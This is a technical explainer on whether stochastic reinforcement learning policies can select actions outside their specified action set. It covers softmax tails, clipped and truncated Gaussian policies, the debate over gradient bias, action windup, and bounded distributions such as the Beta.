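# Can a Randomised AI Policy Act Outside Its Specified Action Set?

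## Action sets, randomised policies and what acting outside means

A randomised (or stochastic) policy is a rule by which an AI system draws each action from a probability distribution, so the same situation can lead to different actions. Such policies come mostly from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for what it does. They control simulated robots, play games and pick the next word of a chatbot's reply. In each case somebody specifies beforehand the actions the system may choose from (its action set), such as a range of motor forces, a list of moves or a vocabulary. By the textbook definition, a randomised policy cannot choose anything else. However, working systems often do not meet this definition, and "outside the action set" has more than one meaning.

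### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An agent (the program that decides) interacts with an environment (everything else) in steps. At each step the agent observes a state, selects an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent's goal is to maximise its long-run reward, even if that means a smaller reward at the next step.

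*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, has a small example that most of this section uses. A robot collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or return to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and if the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3. Sutton and Barto exclude recharging at high charge because it would be foolish there. So the robot has two actions at high charge (search, wait) and three at low charge (search, wait, recharge).

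The example contains two sets that people tend to confuse. The declared action set holds every action that the interface between agent and environment accepts in any state, and here it has three members. The valid set holds only the actions that the current state allows, and at high charge it has two. The rules of a game, physics or a safety requirement can determine which actions are valid. The robot can't recharge at high charge only because its designers think charging a full battery wastes time.

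### What the definition rules out

A randomised policy π chooses action a in state s with probability π(a|s). The actions with probability above zero in a given state form the distribution's support. If the robot at high charge searches 70% of the time and waits 30%, the support is search and wait.

Formally, this support must contain only actions available in the current state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) writes this as Supp(π(τ)) ⊆ Act(s), where τ is the path of states and actions so far, s is the last state on that path, and Act(s) is the set of actions available in s. A policy may take the whole path into account, though a memoryless policy uses only the current state. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) expresses the same condition by requiring the probabilities of the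 available actions to add up to 1, which leaves zero probability for any other action. The more general version in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) also covers continuous actions, such as a steering angle, and requires a probability distribution on the admissible set itself.

A policy in this sense therefore cannot choose an action outside the set. Each outside action has probability zero, so together they have probability zero, however long the policy runs. Randomness does not change this, just as a roll of a standard die is unpredictable but never gives a seven.

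Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives exploration as one reason to randomise a policy, since an agent that always makes the same choice may never discover a better one. Randomness also helps when the agent sees only part of the state, or when an opponent could exploit a predictable player. Outside such cases, randomising often brings no benefit. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* notes that in problems with a single objective, under mild technical conditions, some deterministic policy does as well as the best randomised one. Exploration matters most here because it gives designers a motive to keep some probability on actions that currently look bad.

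The one-line proof works only because the requirement is part of the definition of a policy. A program that puts probability on "recharge" at high charge is not a policy for the can robot's MDP, so the proof does not apply to it. Such programs are common, partly because of a notational shortcut. Sutton and Barto sometimes write a single action set A for all states to keep the formulas short, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts with the same simplification before it brings state-dependent sets back. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, trace how this shortcut became common practice. Graphics processors are fast when they apply one operation to the full table of states and actions, and action sets that vary from state to state leave gaps in that table.

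When every state has the same action set, the support condition excludes only undeclared actions. The model must then treat an invalid action as an ordinary action with some consequence. Reboul and colleagues model it as a move to an absorbing "cemetery" state, which the agent never leaves and where it receives no reward. Sutton and Barto use a milder version in a grid world, where a step off the edge leaves the agent in place and gives a reward of −1. Both approaches are mathematically sound, but they make "the policy stays inside its action set" a much weaker statement than it was for the can robot.

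### Three meanings of "outside"

**Undeclared actions.** Gymnasium, a widely used software library of practice environments, gives every environment an object called the action space. According to the Farama Foundation's *Env*, the reference page for these environments, an action space of Discrete(2) means that the valid actions are 0 and 1. An agent that sends 7 has left the declared set, and the environment's code determines what happens next. In May 2016 a user, JKCooper2 (2016), posted a run of Mountain Car, an exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to rock itself out of a valley. The run's score was impossible to reach with legal actions. The agent had sent the action 20, although the highest legal value was 2. At each step, the environment's code added (action − 1) × 0.001 to the car's velocity, along with a term for gravity, and never checked that the action was in range. Action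 20 therefore gave a push of 0.019, nineteen times the 0.001 from action 2, the strongest legal push.

**Invalid actions.** In Gymnasium's Taxi environment, a cab drives around a grid, picks up a passenger and drops them off. The Farama Foundation lists six actions (four directions, pick up, drop off) and warns that not all of them are valid in every state. For example, the cab cannot drive through a wall or pick up a passenger who is somewhere else. The program accepts these actions by design. Under the Farama Foundation's rules, an illegal pick-up or drop-off loses 10 points, while driving into a wall leaves the cab where it is and loses the usual 1 point per step. An untrained agent that tries to pick up an absent passenger is therefore choosing an action that is in the declared set but invalid in that state.

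**Unlisted effects.** Suppose the can robot knocks a laptop off a desk while searching. "Search" was a declared and valid action, but the model has only two states, both about the battery, so it cannot represent the broken laptop. Sutton and Barto count the robot's own motors and mechanical linkages as part of the environment, since the agent cannot change them at will. An action is only the signal that crosses the boundary between agent and environment, and the designers decide where that boundary lies. In driving, an example from one of the textbook's exercises, the actions could be muscle twitches, pedal and wheel positions, the torque on the tyres, or choices of where to go. A system whose actions are destinations could choose only approved ones and still run red lights on the way.

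A proof about a policy's support can establish whether the policy will choose an undeclared action and, provided that Act(s) is the set of valid actions, whether it will choose an invalid one. It cannot establish anything about effects, because a support contains only actions.

### From the network to the world

Most current policies are neural networks, and an action passes through several components, often built by different people, between the network's last layer and a change in the world. One example is the can robot at high charge, with a network that has one output for each of its three declared actions.

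The *network output* is a list of raw scores, or logits. Say they are 2 for search, 1 for wait and −11.5 for recharge. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that networks produce scores instead of probabilities because a learning step that discourages a bad action could push a stored probability below zero, whereas a score can take any value.

A further function turns the scores into a *distribution* and determines its support. For a short list of actions, this function is normally the softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The robot now has a 73.1% chance of searching, a 26.9% chance of waiting and about a one-in-a-million chance of recharging. For continuous actions, the usual choice is a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose tails extend past any bound.

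Next a *sampler* combines the distribution with random numbers and returns one action. The sampler is separate code and need not match the distribution exactly. In the reinforcement learning of language models, *QaRL* (2026) distinguishes a "learner policy" from a "sampler policy", because the software that generates the text and the software that does the learning assign slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. Samplers can also have bugs. In *Bad behavior of `.multinomial()` function?*, a thread on the forum of the machine-learning library PyTorch, a user posted a test that calls the library's sampling function 100,000 times and reports any result whose probability was zero. A reply pointed to an issue that was already open. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults from August 2025 in the software that runs its Claude models. Some users who wrote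 in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply, and a separate change to how the software selects tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) triggered a hidden compiler bug. Thai characters are in the model's vocabulary, so that output stayed within the declared set, but it no longer followed the probabilities that the model should have produced.

Many systems then apply a *correction*, so the executed action can differ from the sampled one. Some use clipping, which replaces a value outside the bounds with the nearest bound. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.clip_action* gives an example with three motor commands, each with bounds of −1 and 1. The agent sends 5, −2 and 0, and the environment receives 1, −1 and 0. Other systems apply a mask, which removes invalid actions before the policy samples one, or a shield, which uses a model of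 the environment to block or change unsafe choices.

The *environment* receives the output and may check the action again. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.utils.wrappers.assert_out_of_bounds*, from a sister library for several agents, stops the program with an error if the action is not in the action space. Other environments may compute with whatever number they get, as Mountain Car did. The *effect* comes last. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, the agent runs a bioreactor, and its action is a target temperature. A lower-level controller has to work the heating elements to reach that temperature, and the bacteria respond to the heat.

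Someone who reports that a policy never leaves its action set may have checked any one of these stages. With clipping, every executed action can be within bounds even if a large share of the sampled actions are not.

### Zero and nearly zero

A softmax with finite scores gives every action a positive probability, because powers of 2.718… are always positive. This is why the robot still has some chance, here one in a million, of recharging at high charge. Training can keep lowering the score for "recharge" without ever making its probability zero. On a real computer, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic does round the probability to zero when a score is roughly a hundred below the highest one, but this rounding is a poor basis for a guarantee. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) reaches the same result by treating the softmax as the solution to an optimisation problem that rewards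 both high scores and spread, as measured by entropy. The slope of the entropy term grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so the best solution gives every option a positive probability. Sparsemax, an alternative that replaces entropy with a quadratic penalty, gives low-scoring options a probability of exactly zero.

Does one in a million matter? That depends on how many times the system acts. If each step carries a chance e of an outside action, and the steps are independent, then all T steps stay inside with probability (1 − e)^T. The chance of at least one outside action is therefore

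1 − (1 − e)^T

If e is one in a million, the total is 0.1% over a thousand steps, 9.5% over a hundred thousand, 63% over a million and 95% over three million. To keep the total below 1% over a million steps, e has to be about one in a hundred million. The total is zero for every T only if e is exactly zero.

Real steps are rarely independent, and e changes with the state. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lets the chance vary. It multiplies together the values of (1 − p) for all the queries a language model receives, where p is the chance for each query, and subtracts the product from 1. Even without independence, 1 − (1 − e)^T is still an upper limit on the chance of acting outside the set at least once in T steps, provided the chance at each step never exceeds e, whatever happened before. Knowing only that the chance averages e is much less informative.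 If a fault makes one robot in a million choose "recharge" at every step, the average chance is one in a million per step, but the chance that any given robot ever chooses it is also one in a million, however many steps it takes.

Small probabilities are also hard to detect by testing. A trial of a thousand steps would miss the robot's stray action 99.9% of the time. Jones and colleagues study this problem in language models, which developers test on hundreds or thousands of queries and then deploy on billions a day. They estimate the probability of bad behaviour for each query, even when none has occurred, and extrapolate from the highest values. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. The can robot's risk is easier to measure, because testers can read the probability of "recharge" directly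 from the softmax's output, though only for the states they check.

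## Gaussian policies on bounded actions: sampling outside and clipping

The can robot's softmax gave its forbidden action a chance of one in a million. In continuous control, where an action is a number such as a motor torque, the usual policies go out of range far more often, sometimes on most draws. A simulated motor typically accepts commands between −1 and 1. The usual policy is nevertheless a Gaussian, whose density at action a is

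exp(−(a − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

The network outputs the mean μ of a Gaussian for the current state, and the standard deviation σ sets how widely sampled actions spread around it. The Gaussian's density is positive for every real number, so samples can fall outside a bounded range whatever the values of μ and σ. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the Gaussian's popularity in robotics to its intuitive parameters and easily controlled shape. In practice, designers use it despite this mismatch and clip any sampled action that falls outside the range.

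### How often the draws fall outside

If the allowed range is [−1, 1] and the Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, 31.7% of draws fall outside the range. With a standard deviation of 0.5, 4.6% do. Most robots have several motors, and the usual policy draws each motor's command independently, so the formula for the risk over many steps also gives the risk that at least one command falls outside the range in a single step. HalfCheetah, a common benchmark that simulates a running robot, has six motors.

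| Mean | Standard deviation | One command outside | At least one of six outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.006% | 0.04% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4.6% | 24% |
| 0 | 1 | 31.7% | 90% |
| 0 | 2 | 61.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 42.1% | 96% |

Over an episode of a thousand steps, even the 0.04% in the first row grows to about 32%.

A mean of 0 is also the most favourable case. If the best action is full throttle, training moves the mean towards 1. A Gaussian centred on a bound has at least half its probability outside the bounds, however small its standard deviation, so reducing the noise can't solve the problem in general.

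The formula for several motors closely matches the results of one simulation. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, trained a policy to make simulated human legs walk using 80 muscles. In one version, the range for the raw samples was −10 to 10. About 3.9% of individual samples fell outside it, but at least one of the 80 did on 95.9% of steps. The formula, which assumes independent draws, gives 95.8%.

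### What the environment receives

Clipping to [−1, 1] leaves the density inside the range unchanged, but moves all the probability below −1 to exactly −1 and all the probability above 1 to exactly 1. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the executed action is −1 with probability 15.9%, 1 with probability 15.9%, and otherwise somewhere in between. Fujita and Maeda (2018), in *Clipped Action Policy Gradient*, call this a clipped distribution. A truncated distribution instead discards the tails and scales up the density inside the range.

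As long as the clipping code runs and has the right bounds, the executed action always stays within the range, but clipping guarantees nothing else about the action. It turns every overshoot, however slight, into the most extreme command the motor accepts in that direction. As the Gaussian's standard deviation grows, the probabilities of full reverse and full forward each approach one half.

The walking legs came close to this extreme. Each muscle accepts a command between 0 and 1, and with a clipped Gaussian, 87.9% of the executed commands were exactly 0 or exactly 1. He et al. first suspected muscle physics, since simulated muscles take time to activate and relax. But bypassing that delay, or making activation and relaxation equally fast, made almost no difference. A policy for 14 motors on the same skeleton had only about 10% of its commands near a bound and earned a similar total reward,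 so comparing rewards alone would not have shown the difference.

Extreme commands can work well. He et al. cite earlier work in which policies that used only the extreme values solved a range of control tasks. Fujita and Maeda count the lumps of probability at the bounds as an advantage, because a clipped Gaussian can choose full throttle with high probability by moving its mean past the bound, whereas a Beta or truncated Gaussian policy has to become nearly deterministic to stay close to full throttle.

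### Does clipping bias the gradient?

Clipping determines which action the environment receives, but the learning algorithm also uses an action in its update, and researchers have disagreed about whether clipping corrupts that update. A policy gradient method estimates how expected reward would change if the policy's parameters changed slightly. For each sampled action, it computes the score, which is the gradient of log π(a|s), multiplies it by the return that followed, and averages the products. For a Gaussian's mean, the score is (a − μ)/σ², so an action above the mean that led to a high return raises the mean.

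In 2017, Po-Wei Chou, Daniel Maturana and Sebastian Scherer argued that clipping biases this estimate, making it wrong even on average, and proposed Beta policies instead. Liu and colleagues repeat the argument. Williams, Schlossman and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces*, also say that putting the clipped action into the formula causes significant bias. But Fujita and Maeda proved that the usual estimator is unbiased when the environment does the clipping. These claims are compatible because they concern different choices of a.

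A case with one motor and one step shows the difference. The reward equals the executed action, so full forward earns 1 and full reverse earns −1. The policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the score equals a. A small increase in the mean changes the executed action only if the draw was inside the range, so the true gradient is the probability that a draw falls inside it, 0.683.

*With the raw sample in the score*, a draw of 2.5 earns a reward of 1 and contributes 1 × 2.5. On average, draws inside the range contribute 0.199 and draws outside it contribute 0.484. The total is 0.683, which is correct.

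When the score is computed from the clipped sample, the same draw contributes 1 × 1. The draws inside the range still contribute 0.199, but those outside contribute only 0.317. The total is 0.516, about 24% too low, and more data won't correct the error.

The error can also produce a nonzero gradient estimate when the true gradient is 0. Suppose every action earns a reward of 1 and the mean is 0.5. The estimate averages 0 with the raw sample but −0.17 with the clipped sample, which pulls the mean towards the middle of the range. If every action earns −1 instead, the clipped sample pushes the mean outwards. Subtracting the average reward first, as most implementations do, would remove the error in both cases but not in the earlier example.

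Fujita and Maeda's general proof uses the fact that every action above the upper bound has the same consequences as the bound. The return is therefore constant over that region and comes outside the integral. The remaining integral, of π times the gradient of log π, equals the gradient of the probability of sampling an action above the bound, which is what the algorithm needs for those draws. The same argument works below the lower bound.

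Ciosek and Whiteson (2018) note in *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* that the standard method assumes the action in the formula is the one the environment executes. Fujita and Maeda's proof satisfies this assumption by treating clipping as part of the environment. The environment then accepts any real number, so the declared action set is the whole number line and a Gaussian policy cannot leave it. The mathematics is sound, but it depends on moving the boundary between agent and environment. If the action set is instead [−1, 1], the clipped distribution stays inside it but the Gaussian does not.

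The proof also holds only if returns are constant beyond the bounds. Many algorithms replace the observed return with the prediction of a critic, a second network that learns to estimate it. Suppose that in the one-motor example the critic has seen only clipped actions, has correctly learned that reward equals action, and extends this line past the bounds. It then predicts a reward of 2.5 for a draw of 2.5. The average gradient estimate rises to 1.0, which is 46% too high, even though the score is computed from the raw sample. *Marginal Policy Gradients* (Eisenach, Yang and colleagues, 2018) similarly summarises the 2017 result as showing that clipping can introduce bias, depending on how the algorithm models the returns.

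Eisenach and colleagues describe a trade-off between updating with the clipped action and updating with the raw one. Using the clipped action is "off-policy", because the data come from a different distribution than the one in the formula. Using the raw action makes individual estimates scatter more than necessary (high variance).

Fujita and Maeda's proof does not cover every way of training a policy. Some methods differentiate the critic's prediction with respect to the action and pass the result back through the clipping function. That function has a slope of 1 inside the range and 0 outside, so an out-of-range action gives no information about how to change the policy. The problem is not specific to Gaussian policies. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) reports distorted gradients from hard clipping in a flow-based policy, where a network turns random noise directly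 into an action.

### Reducing the noise

Fujita and Maeda also proposed a lower-variance estimator, clipped action policy gradient (CAPG). Draws of 1.1 and 2.5 have the same effect on the environment when both are clipped to 1, so CAPG gives them the same score. It leaves the score unchanged inside the range. Above the upper bound, it replaces log π(a|s) with the logarithm of the total probability above that bound, and it does the same below the lower one. In the one-motor example, every draw above 1 then has a score of 1.525, the average of the scores it replaces. The estimate still averages 0.683, but its variance falls by 14%, from 0.447 to 0.384.

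This is also the ordinary policy gradient for the clipped distribution, so it fits the view that the action set is [−1, 1]. Fujita and Maeda's proof for several motors requires the motors' commands to be independent. Eisenach and colleagues later removed that condition and proved a stronger result about the variance.

In the simplest of the original 2018 experiments, the reward was highest at 0, and Fujita and Maeda estimated the gradient 10,000 times for each setting, using five actions per estimate. CAPG had lower variance in every setting and no visible bias. Its advantage shrank when the policy's variance was 0.1, because only about 0.16% of draws then fall outside the bounds. In training runs, the advantage also nearly vanished with batches of 100 actions, because averaging over more actions removes most of the noise.

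They then trained policies in ten simulated control tasks, with 50 runs for each combination of task, estimator and learning algorithm. The algorithms were proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which both limit how far each update can change the policy. In the text, they report that CAPG brought significant improvements in three tasks with PPO and seven with TRPO. However, the p-values in their results table support seven with PPO and four with TRPO, which also fits their remark that PPO was more affected. The largest gains came in longer runs with a simulated humanoid, where CAPG raised the average score over training by 17% with PPO and 22% with TRPO. In many other cases the difference was small.

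Choosing the right sample matters more than choosing between these two estimators, because the wrong sample makes the gradient wrong on average. He and colleagues report that in their PPO experiments, Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of learning algorithms, clips only the copy of the action that goes to the environment and stores the raw sample for learning. Fujita and Maeda's proof covers this choice. Gymnasium's clipping wrapper also sits on the environment's side, so a learning program that uses it can keep the raw sample. Custom code can introduce the error if it overwrites the action with its clipped value before saving it.

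### Why policies drift past the bounds

An unbiased gradient does not keep the policy inside its range. In the one-motor example, suppose training has already moved the mean to 3. Only 2.3% of draws now fall inside the range, and the true gradient is 0.023. It is still positive because raising the mean further makes draws below full throttle even rarer. The algorithm is correctly maximising the reward, which includes no penalty for a mean of 3, 5 or 50.

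Williams and colleagues call this "action windup", after a similar fault in conventional controllers that keep accumulating error while a motor is at its limit. It is harmful because the agent stops exploring. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, only about one draw in 30,000 falls inside the range. The policy is still random, but the environment receives the same command almost every time, so the agent has little chance of finding out whether a gentler action would be better.

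Their remedy is to penalise the squared distance by which the mean exceeds the limit. The algorithm raises the penalty's weight when the excess is too large and lowers it when the excess is small. In their implementation, the penalty begins slightly inside the limit, at about 0.9. In a simulation of a space shuttle's re-entry, the penalty increased the average return. But it applies only to the mean, so a policy with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5 still draws 42% of its actions outside the limits (see the table above).

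The standard deviation can also grow because PPO often includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random so that it keeps exploring. A Gaussian's entropy is log σ plus a constant, so doubling the standard deviation σ always adds the same amount to the bonus, even when nearly all the extra spread lies outside the range. In a version that replaced clipping with a smooth squashing function, He and colleagues found that removing the bonus reduced the share of muscle commands near a bound from 71% to 30%.

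In the clipped version, both the mean and the standard deviation pushed commands outside the range. The mean lay outside it in 82% of the states the policy visited. He and colleagues then recalculated the commands for the same states with one cause removed at a time. With the randomness removed and the means unchanged, 82% of commands were still exactly at a bound. With the means moved to the centre and the learned randomness kept, 76% were. Switching off the randomness after training, a common practice, would therefore not have brought this policy back inside the range.

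*Truncated Gaussian Policy for Debiased Continuous Control* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that truncated Gaussian policies use boundary actions much less often than ordinary Gaussian policies and generally outperform them. The bias in the title is "boundary action bias", a tendency to sample too many actions at the limits. It differs from the bias in the gradient dispute and can occur even when the gradient estimate is correct on average.

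### The skateboarding robot

Liu and colleagues give a different explanation for the drift. They trained a four-legged robot to ride a skateboard, pushing off with its feet and then gliding with all four on the board. Some rewards were sparse, since the robot earned them only for making the right contacts. With a Beta policy, the physical robot succeeded in 60% to 100% of trials, depending on the terrain. With a Gaussian policy, the same method failed in all six test conditions, as did an older Gaussian-based method, with torques large enough to trigger the joints' protection mechanism.

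The paper attributes this to a feedback loop. When rewards are hard to find, the policy's distribution widens to explore more actions. More samples then fall outside the bounds, and the term (a − μ)² in the gradient for the standard deviation grows, which widens the distribution further. An appendix derives the bias that results from putting the clipped action into the formula, which the paper argues nudges the policy out of range.

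The failures are good evidence that a clipped Gaussian can be a poor choice for a real robot, but the explanation is less convincing. The derivation shows that the bias is not zero but does not establish its direction. In the one-motor example, where the best action is at the bound, the clipped sample made the outward pull too weak. The loop also depends on very large values of (a − μ)², which arise when the formula uses the raw sample, and that version has no bias. Stable-Baselines3 stored the raw samples of He and colleagues' walking policy, yet most of the policy's means still left the range. Windup and the entropy bonus could explain both cases, since Liu and colleagues' training objective also included an entropy bonus. Their experiments replaced the Gaussian with a Beta but did not vary which sample went into the formula, so they cannot separate these causes.

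### Fitting a target near the edge

A Gaussian can also put probability outside the action bounds when it is fitted to a distribution that lies entirely inside them. This matters in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. Many such methods first compute an improved target distribution and then fit a simpler policy to it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of the second step in *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization*. Their target had 80% of its weight in a narrow peak at −0.96 and 20% in a broader one at −0.72, with nothing below −1. They fitted a single Gaussian to it under two training objectives and clipped the result to [−1, 1].

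| Objective | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability outside | Average reward after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence | −0.907 | 0.105 | 18.8% | 0.383 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.953 | 0.025 | 3.3% | 0.703 |

Both objectives measure how far apart two distributions are. The forward KL divergence heavily penalises a fit that gives little probability to actions that are common in the target. The Gaussian therefore widened to cover both peaks and, because it is symmetrical, also spread past −1. Clipping then moved 18.8% of the draws to exactly −1, where the reward is about 0.28, compared with about 1 at the main peak. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also penalises probability where the target has little, which kept its fit narrow.

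The narrower fit practically never chooses the actions around the smaller peak, which make up a fifth of the target, because its centre is more than nine standard deviations away. This hardly affects the reward in this test. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a more realistic offline task. A method based on forward KL increasingly pushed its policy below the minimum action of −1, while their method kept most of the probability within the bounds. The training objective can therefore change the share of probability outside the bounds by a factor of almost six, but it cannot make that share zero for a Gaussian.

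## Continuous distributions that cannot leave the set

Designers who want no probability outside the bounds have to use a different distribution, usually the Beta distribution, a Gaussian squashed by the tanh function, or the truncated Gaussian. On a fixed range such as [−1, 1], all three satisfy the support condition without any correction after sampling. The problem is harder when the valid set changes with the state, or when the limit on one motor depends on what the other motors are doing.

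### The Beta distribution

The Beta distribution covers the numbers from 0 to 1. Its density is

x^(α−1) · (1 − x)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where the network outputs α and β, and B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. To cover [−1, 1], the program computes a = 2x − 1. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2021), in *Proximal Policy Optimization with Continuous Bounded Action Space via the Beta Distribution*, pass each network output z through the softplus function, log(1 + e^z), and add 1. Both parameters then exceed 1, which gives the density a single peak and makes it fall to zero at the bounds.

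A Beta policy with α = β = 2 rarely acts near the bounds. Its density on [−1, 1] is 0.75(1 − a²) and its standard deviation is 0.447. Only about 0.015% of draws land within 0.01 of a bound, whereas a clipped Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would put 2.7% of its commands there. When both parameters are above 1, a Beta policy's spread is also limited, since its standard deviation on [−1, 1] is always below 0.577, the value for a uniform distribution.

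Petrazzini and Antonelo compared Beta and Gaussian policies on two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving a racing car from images. They trained five agents of each kind with PPO and tested each agent for 100 episodes. On the landing task, the Beta agents averaged 273.6 points and the Gaussian agents 219.0. On the driving task, all five Beta agents passed the 900-point threshold for solving it, and none of the Gaussian agents did.

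Petrazzini and Antonelo attribute the difference to the gradient bias that Chou and colleagues described in 2017. But Fujita and Maeda proved that this bias does not arise when the environment clips the actions, so the Beta policy probably did better for some other reason.

### The tanh-squashed Gaussian

A second approach draws a number u from an ordinary Gaussian and executes a = tanh(u). The tanh function maps every real number to a value between −1 and 1. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm that rewards the policy for its entropy as well as its results, uses this construction.

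The learning algorithm needs the probability density of a, which differs from the density of u:

log π(a|s) = log N(u; μ, σ²) − log(1 − tanh²(u))

Here N is the Gaussian density. The last term is the change-of-variables term, which accounts for how much tanh compresses the number line. Around u = 2 the slope of tanh is 0.071, so an interval of length 0.01 shrinks to about 0.0007. The same probability is spread over about a fourteenth of the length, so the density is about 14 times as high. With several motors, the program adds one such term per motor.

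This compression can give the squashed density two peaks. With a mean of 0, this happens whenever the standard deviation is above 0.71. At a standard deviation of 1, the peaks are at about −0.96 and 0.96, with a dip at 0. If a designer starts training with a wide Gaussian to explore the whole range, the policy will therefore mostly explore near the ends.

In exact mathematics tanh(u) never reaches 1, but computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1 when u is large enough. The threshold is about 9 for 32-bit numbers, 19 for 64-bit numbers and 4.5 for 16-bit half precision. If the action range includes its endpoints, an action of exactly 1 is still valid, so the rounding does not break containment. However, it can break training, because the program then calculates 1 − tanh²(u) as 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity.

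Lu, Dun and colleagues (2026), in *FastDSAC*, avoid this loss of precision with an equivalent formula:

log(1 − tanh²(u)) = 2(log 2 − u − softplus(−2u))

At u = 10 this gives −18.6, while the direct calculation in 32-bit arithmetic gives minus infinity. The program has to keep u, because it can't recover u from a stored action of exactly 1. Stretching [−1, 1] to a motor's real limits also involves rounding, which can put the result very slightly past a limit. A final clip brings it back to the limit.

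Lu and colleagues do not use tanh for the actions their robots take in training, partly because its gradient nearly vanishes close to the bounds. They use a plain Gaussian, which is unbounded even though they limit its mean and standard deviation. When estimating the value of future actions, they use what they call a truncated Gaussian, with the formula μ + c·tanh(u − μ). This keeps an action within a distance c of the mean, but not necessarily in the action set. With a mean of 0.9 and c = 0.5, the result could come close to 1.4.

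### The truncated Gaussian

For a true truncated Gaussian on a range from l to h, the density inside the range is

N(a; μ, σ²) / Z, where Z = Φ((h − μ)/σ) − Φ((l − μ)/σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below x, so Z is the share of the original Gaussian that lies inside the range. For the mean of 0.9 and standard deviation of 0.5 in the previous section's table, the upper bound is 0.2 standard deviations above the mean and the lower bound is 3.8 below it, so Z = 0.5793 − 0.0001, or about 58%. Truncation therefore multiplies the density inside the range by 1/0.579, or about 1.73.

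Clipping would move the 42% of the probability that lies above 1 to exactly 1, but truncation spreads it over the interior. The network outputs a mean of 0.9 in both cases, but the average executed action is 0.75 with clipping and 0.56 with truncation.

Sampling takes one random number y between 0 and 1:

a = μ + σ · Φ⁻¹(Φ((l − μ)/σ) + y·Z)

In the example, y = 0.5 gives an action of 0.62. Every y gives an action inside the range, so no draw is discarded. But the calculation can fail if the mean is far outside the range. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, Z is below 10⁻²³. A direct 32-bit calculation rounds this to zero, and the program then divides by zero. Lee and colleagues prevent this by passing the mean through tanh, which keeps it inside the range.

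They compared these distributions by training PPO policies on eight simulated robot tasks, with ten runs per setting. In five of the tasks, roughly 10% to 30% of the clipped Gaussian's actions were within 0.01 of a bound. The bounded distributions kept this share to about 2% at most, but this did not make them better overall. The clipped Gaussian's normalised score across the tasks was 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the plain truncated Gaussian, 0.45 for the tanh version and 0.31 for the Beta. Petrazzini and Antonelo's result for the Beta policy therefore doesn't carry over to these tasks.

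Lee and colleagues suggest that the bounded distributions overcorrect, since full throttle is sometimes the right action and these policies rarely choose it. Their best policy, which scored 0.75, is a truncated Gaussian that shrinks its standard deviation σ as its mean μ approaches a bound. On [−1, 1] it multiplies σ by 0.99·√(1 − μ²) + 0.01, so at a mean of 0.9 a σ of 0.5 becomes 0.22. The policy can then settle near a bound without ever sampling past it. The advantage they report over ordinary Gaussians comes mainly from this version. The plain truncated Gaussian scored higher than the clipped one only when training began with a standard deviation of 1, and the margin was small (0.44 to 0.37).

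### Sets with coupled dimensions

If the limits on each motor do not depend on the other motors, the valid set is a box, and the program can truncate each motor's Gaussian separately. The limits may change from state to state, as long as the program knows them before it samples.

Many real limits are coupled. Suppose two motors share a power supply that limits |a₁| + |a₂| to at most 1. The valid set is a diamond inside the square [−1, 1]², and either motor can run at full power only if the other is off. The largest box that fits inside the diamond limits each motor to [−0.5, 0.5] and excludes half of the valid actions, including full power on either motor.

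Stolz, Thumm and colleagues (2024) proposed three ways to handle such sets in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, provided the sets are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. They call the methods continuous action masks, after the masks that remove invalid moves in games.

**The ray mask** shrinks the full action range towards the centre of the valid set. It draws a line from the centre c through the sampled action a, measures the distance along that line to the edge of the full range and to the edge of the valid set, and scales a by the ratio:

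a′ = c + (distance to edge of valid set / distance to edge of full range) · (a − c)

If the policy samples (0.8, 0.8) in the two-motor example, the line leaves the square at (1, 1) and the diamond at (0.5, 0.5). The ratio is one half, so the motors receive (0.4, 0.4).

**The generator mask** requires the valid set to be a zonotope, a shape made by applying a linear map to a cube. The policy chooses a point β in the cube, which Stolz and colleagues call the latent action space, and the program computes a′ = c + Gβ, where the matrix G contains the directions that span the zonotope. For the diamond, c is zero and the directions are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The latent point (1, 1) maps to (1, 0), which is full power on the first motor. A zonotope can have more directions than there are motors, and the policy then has to choose more numbers than the environment receives.

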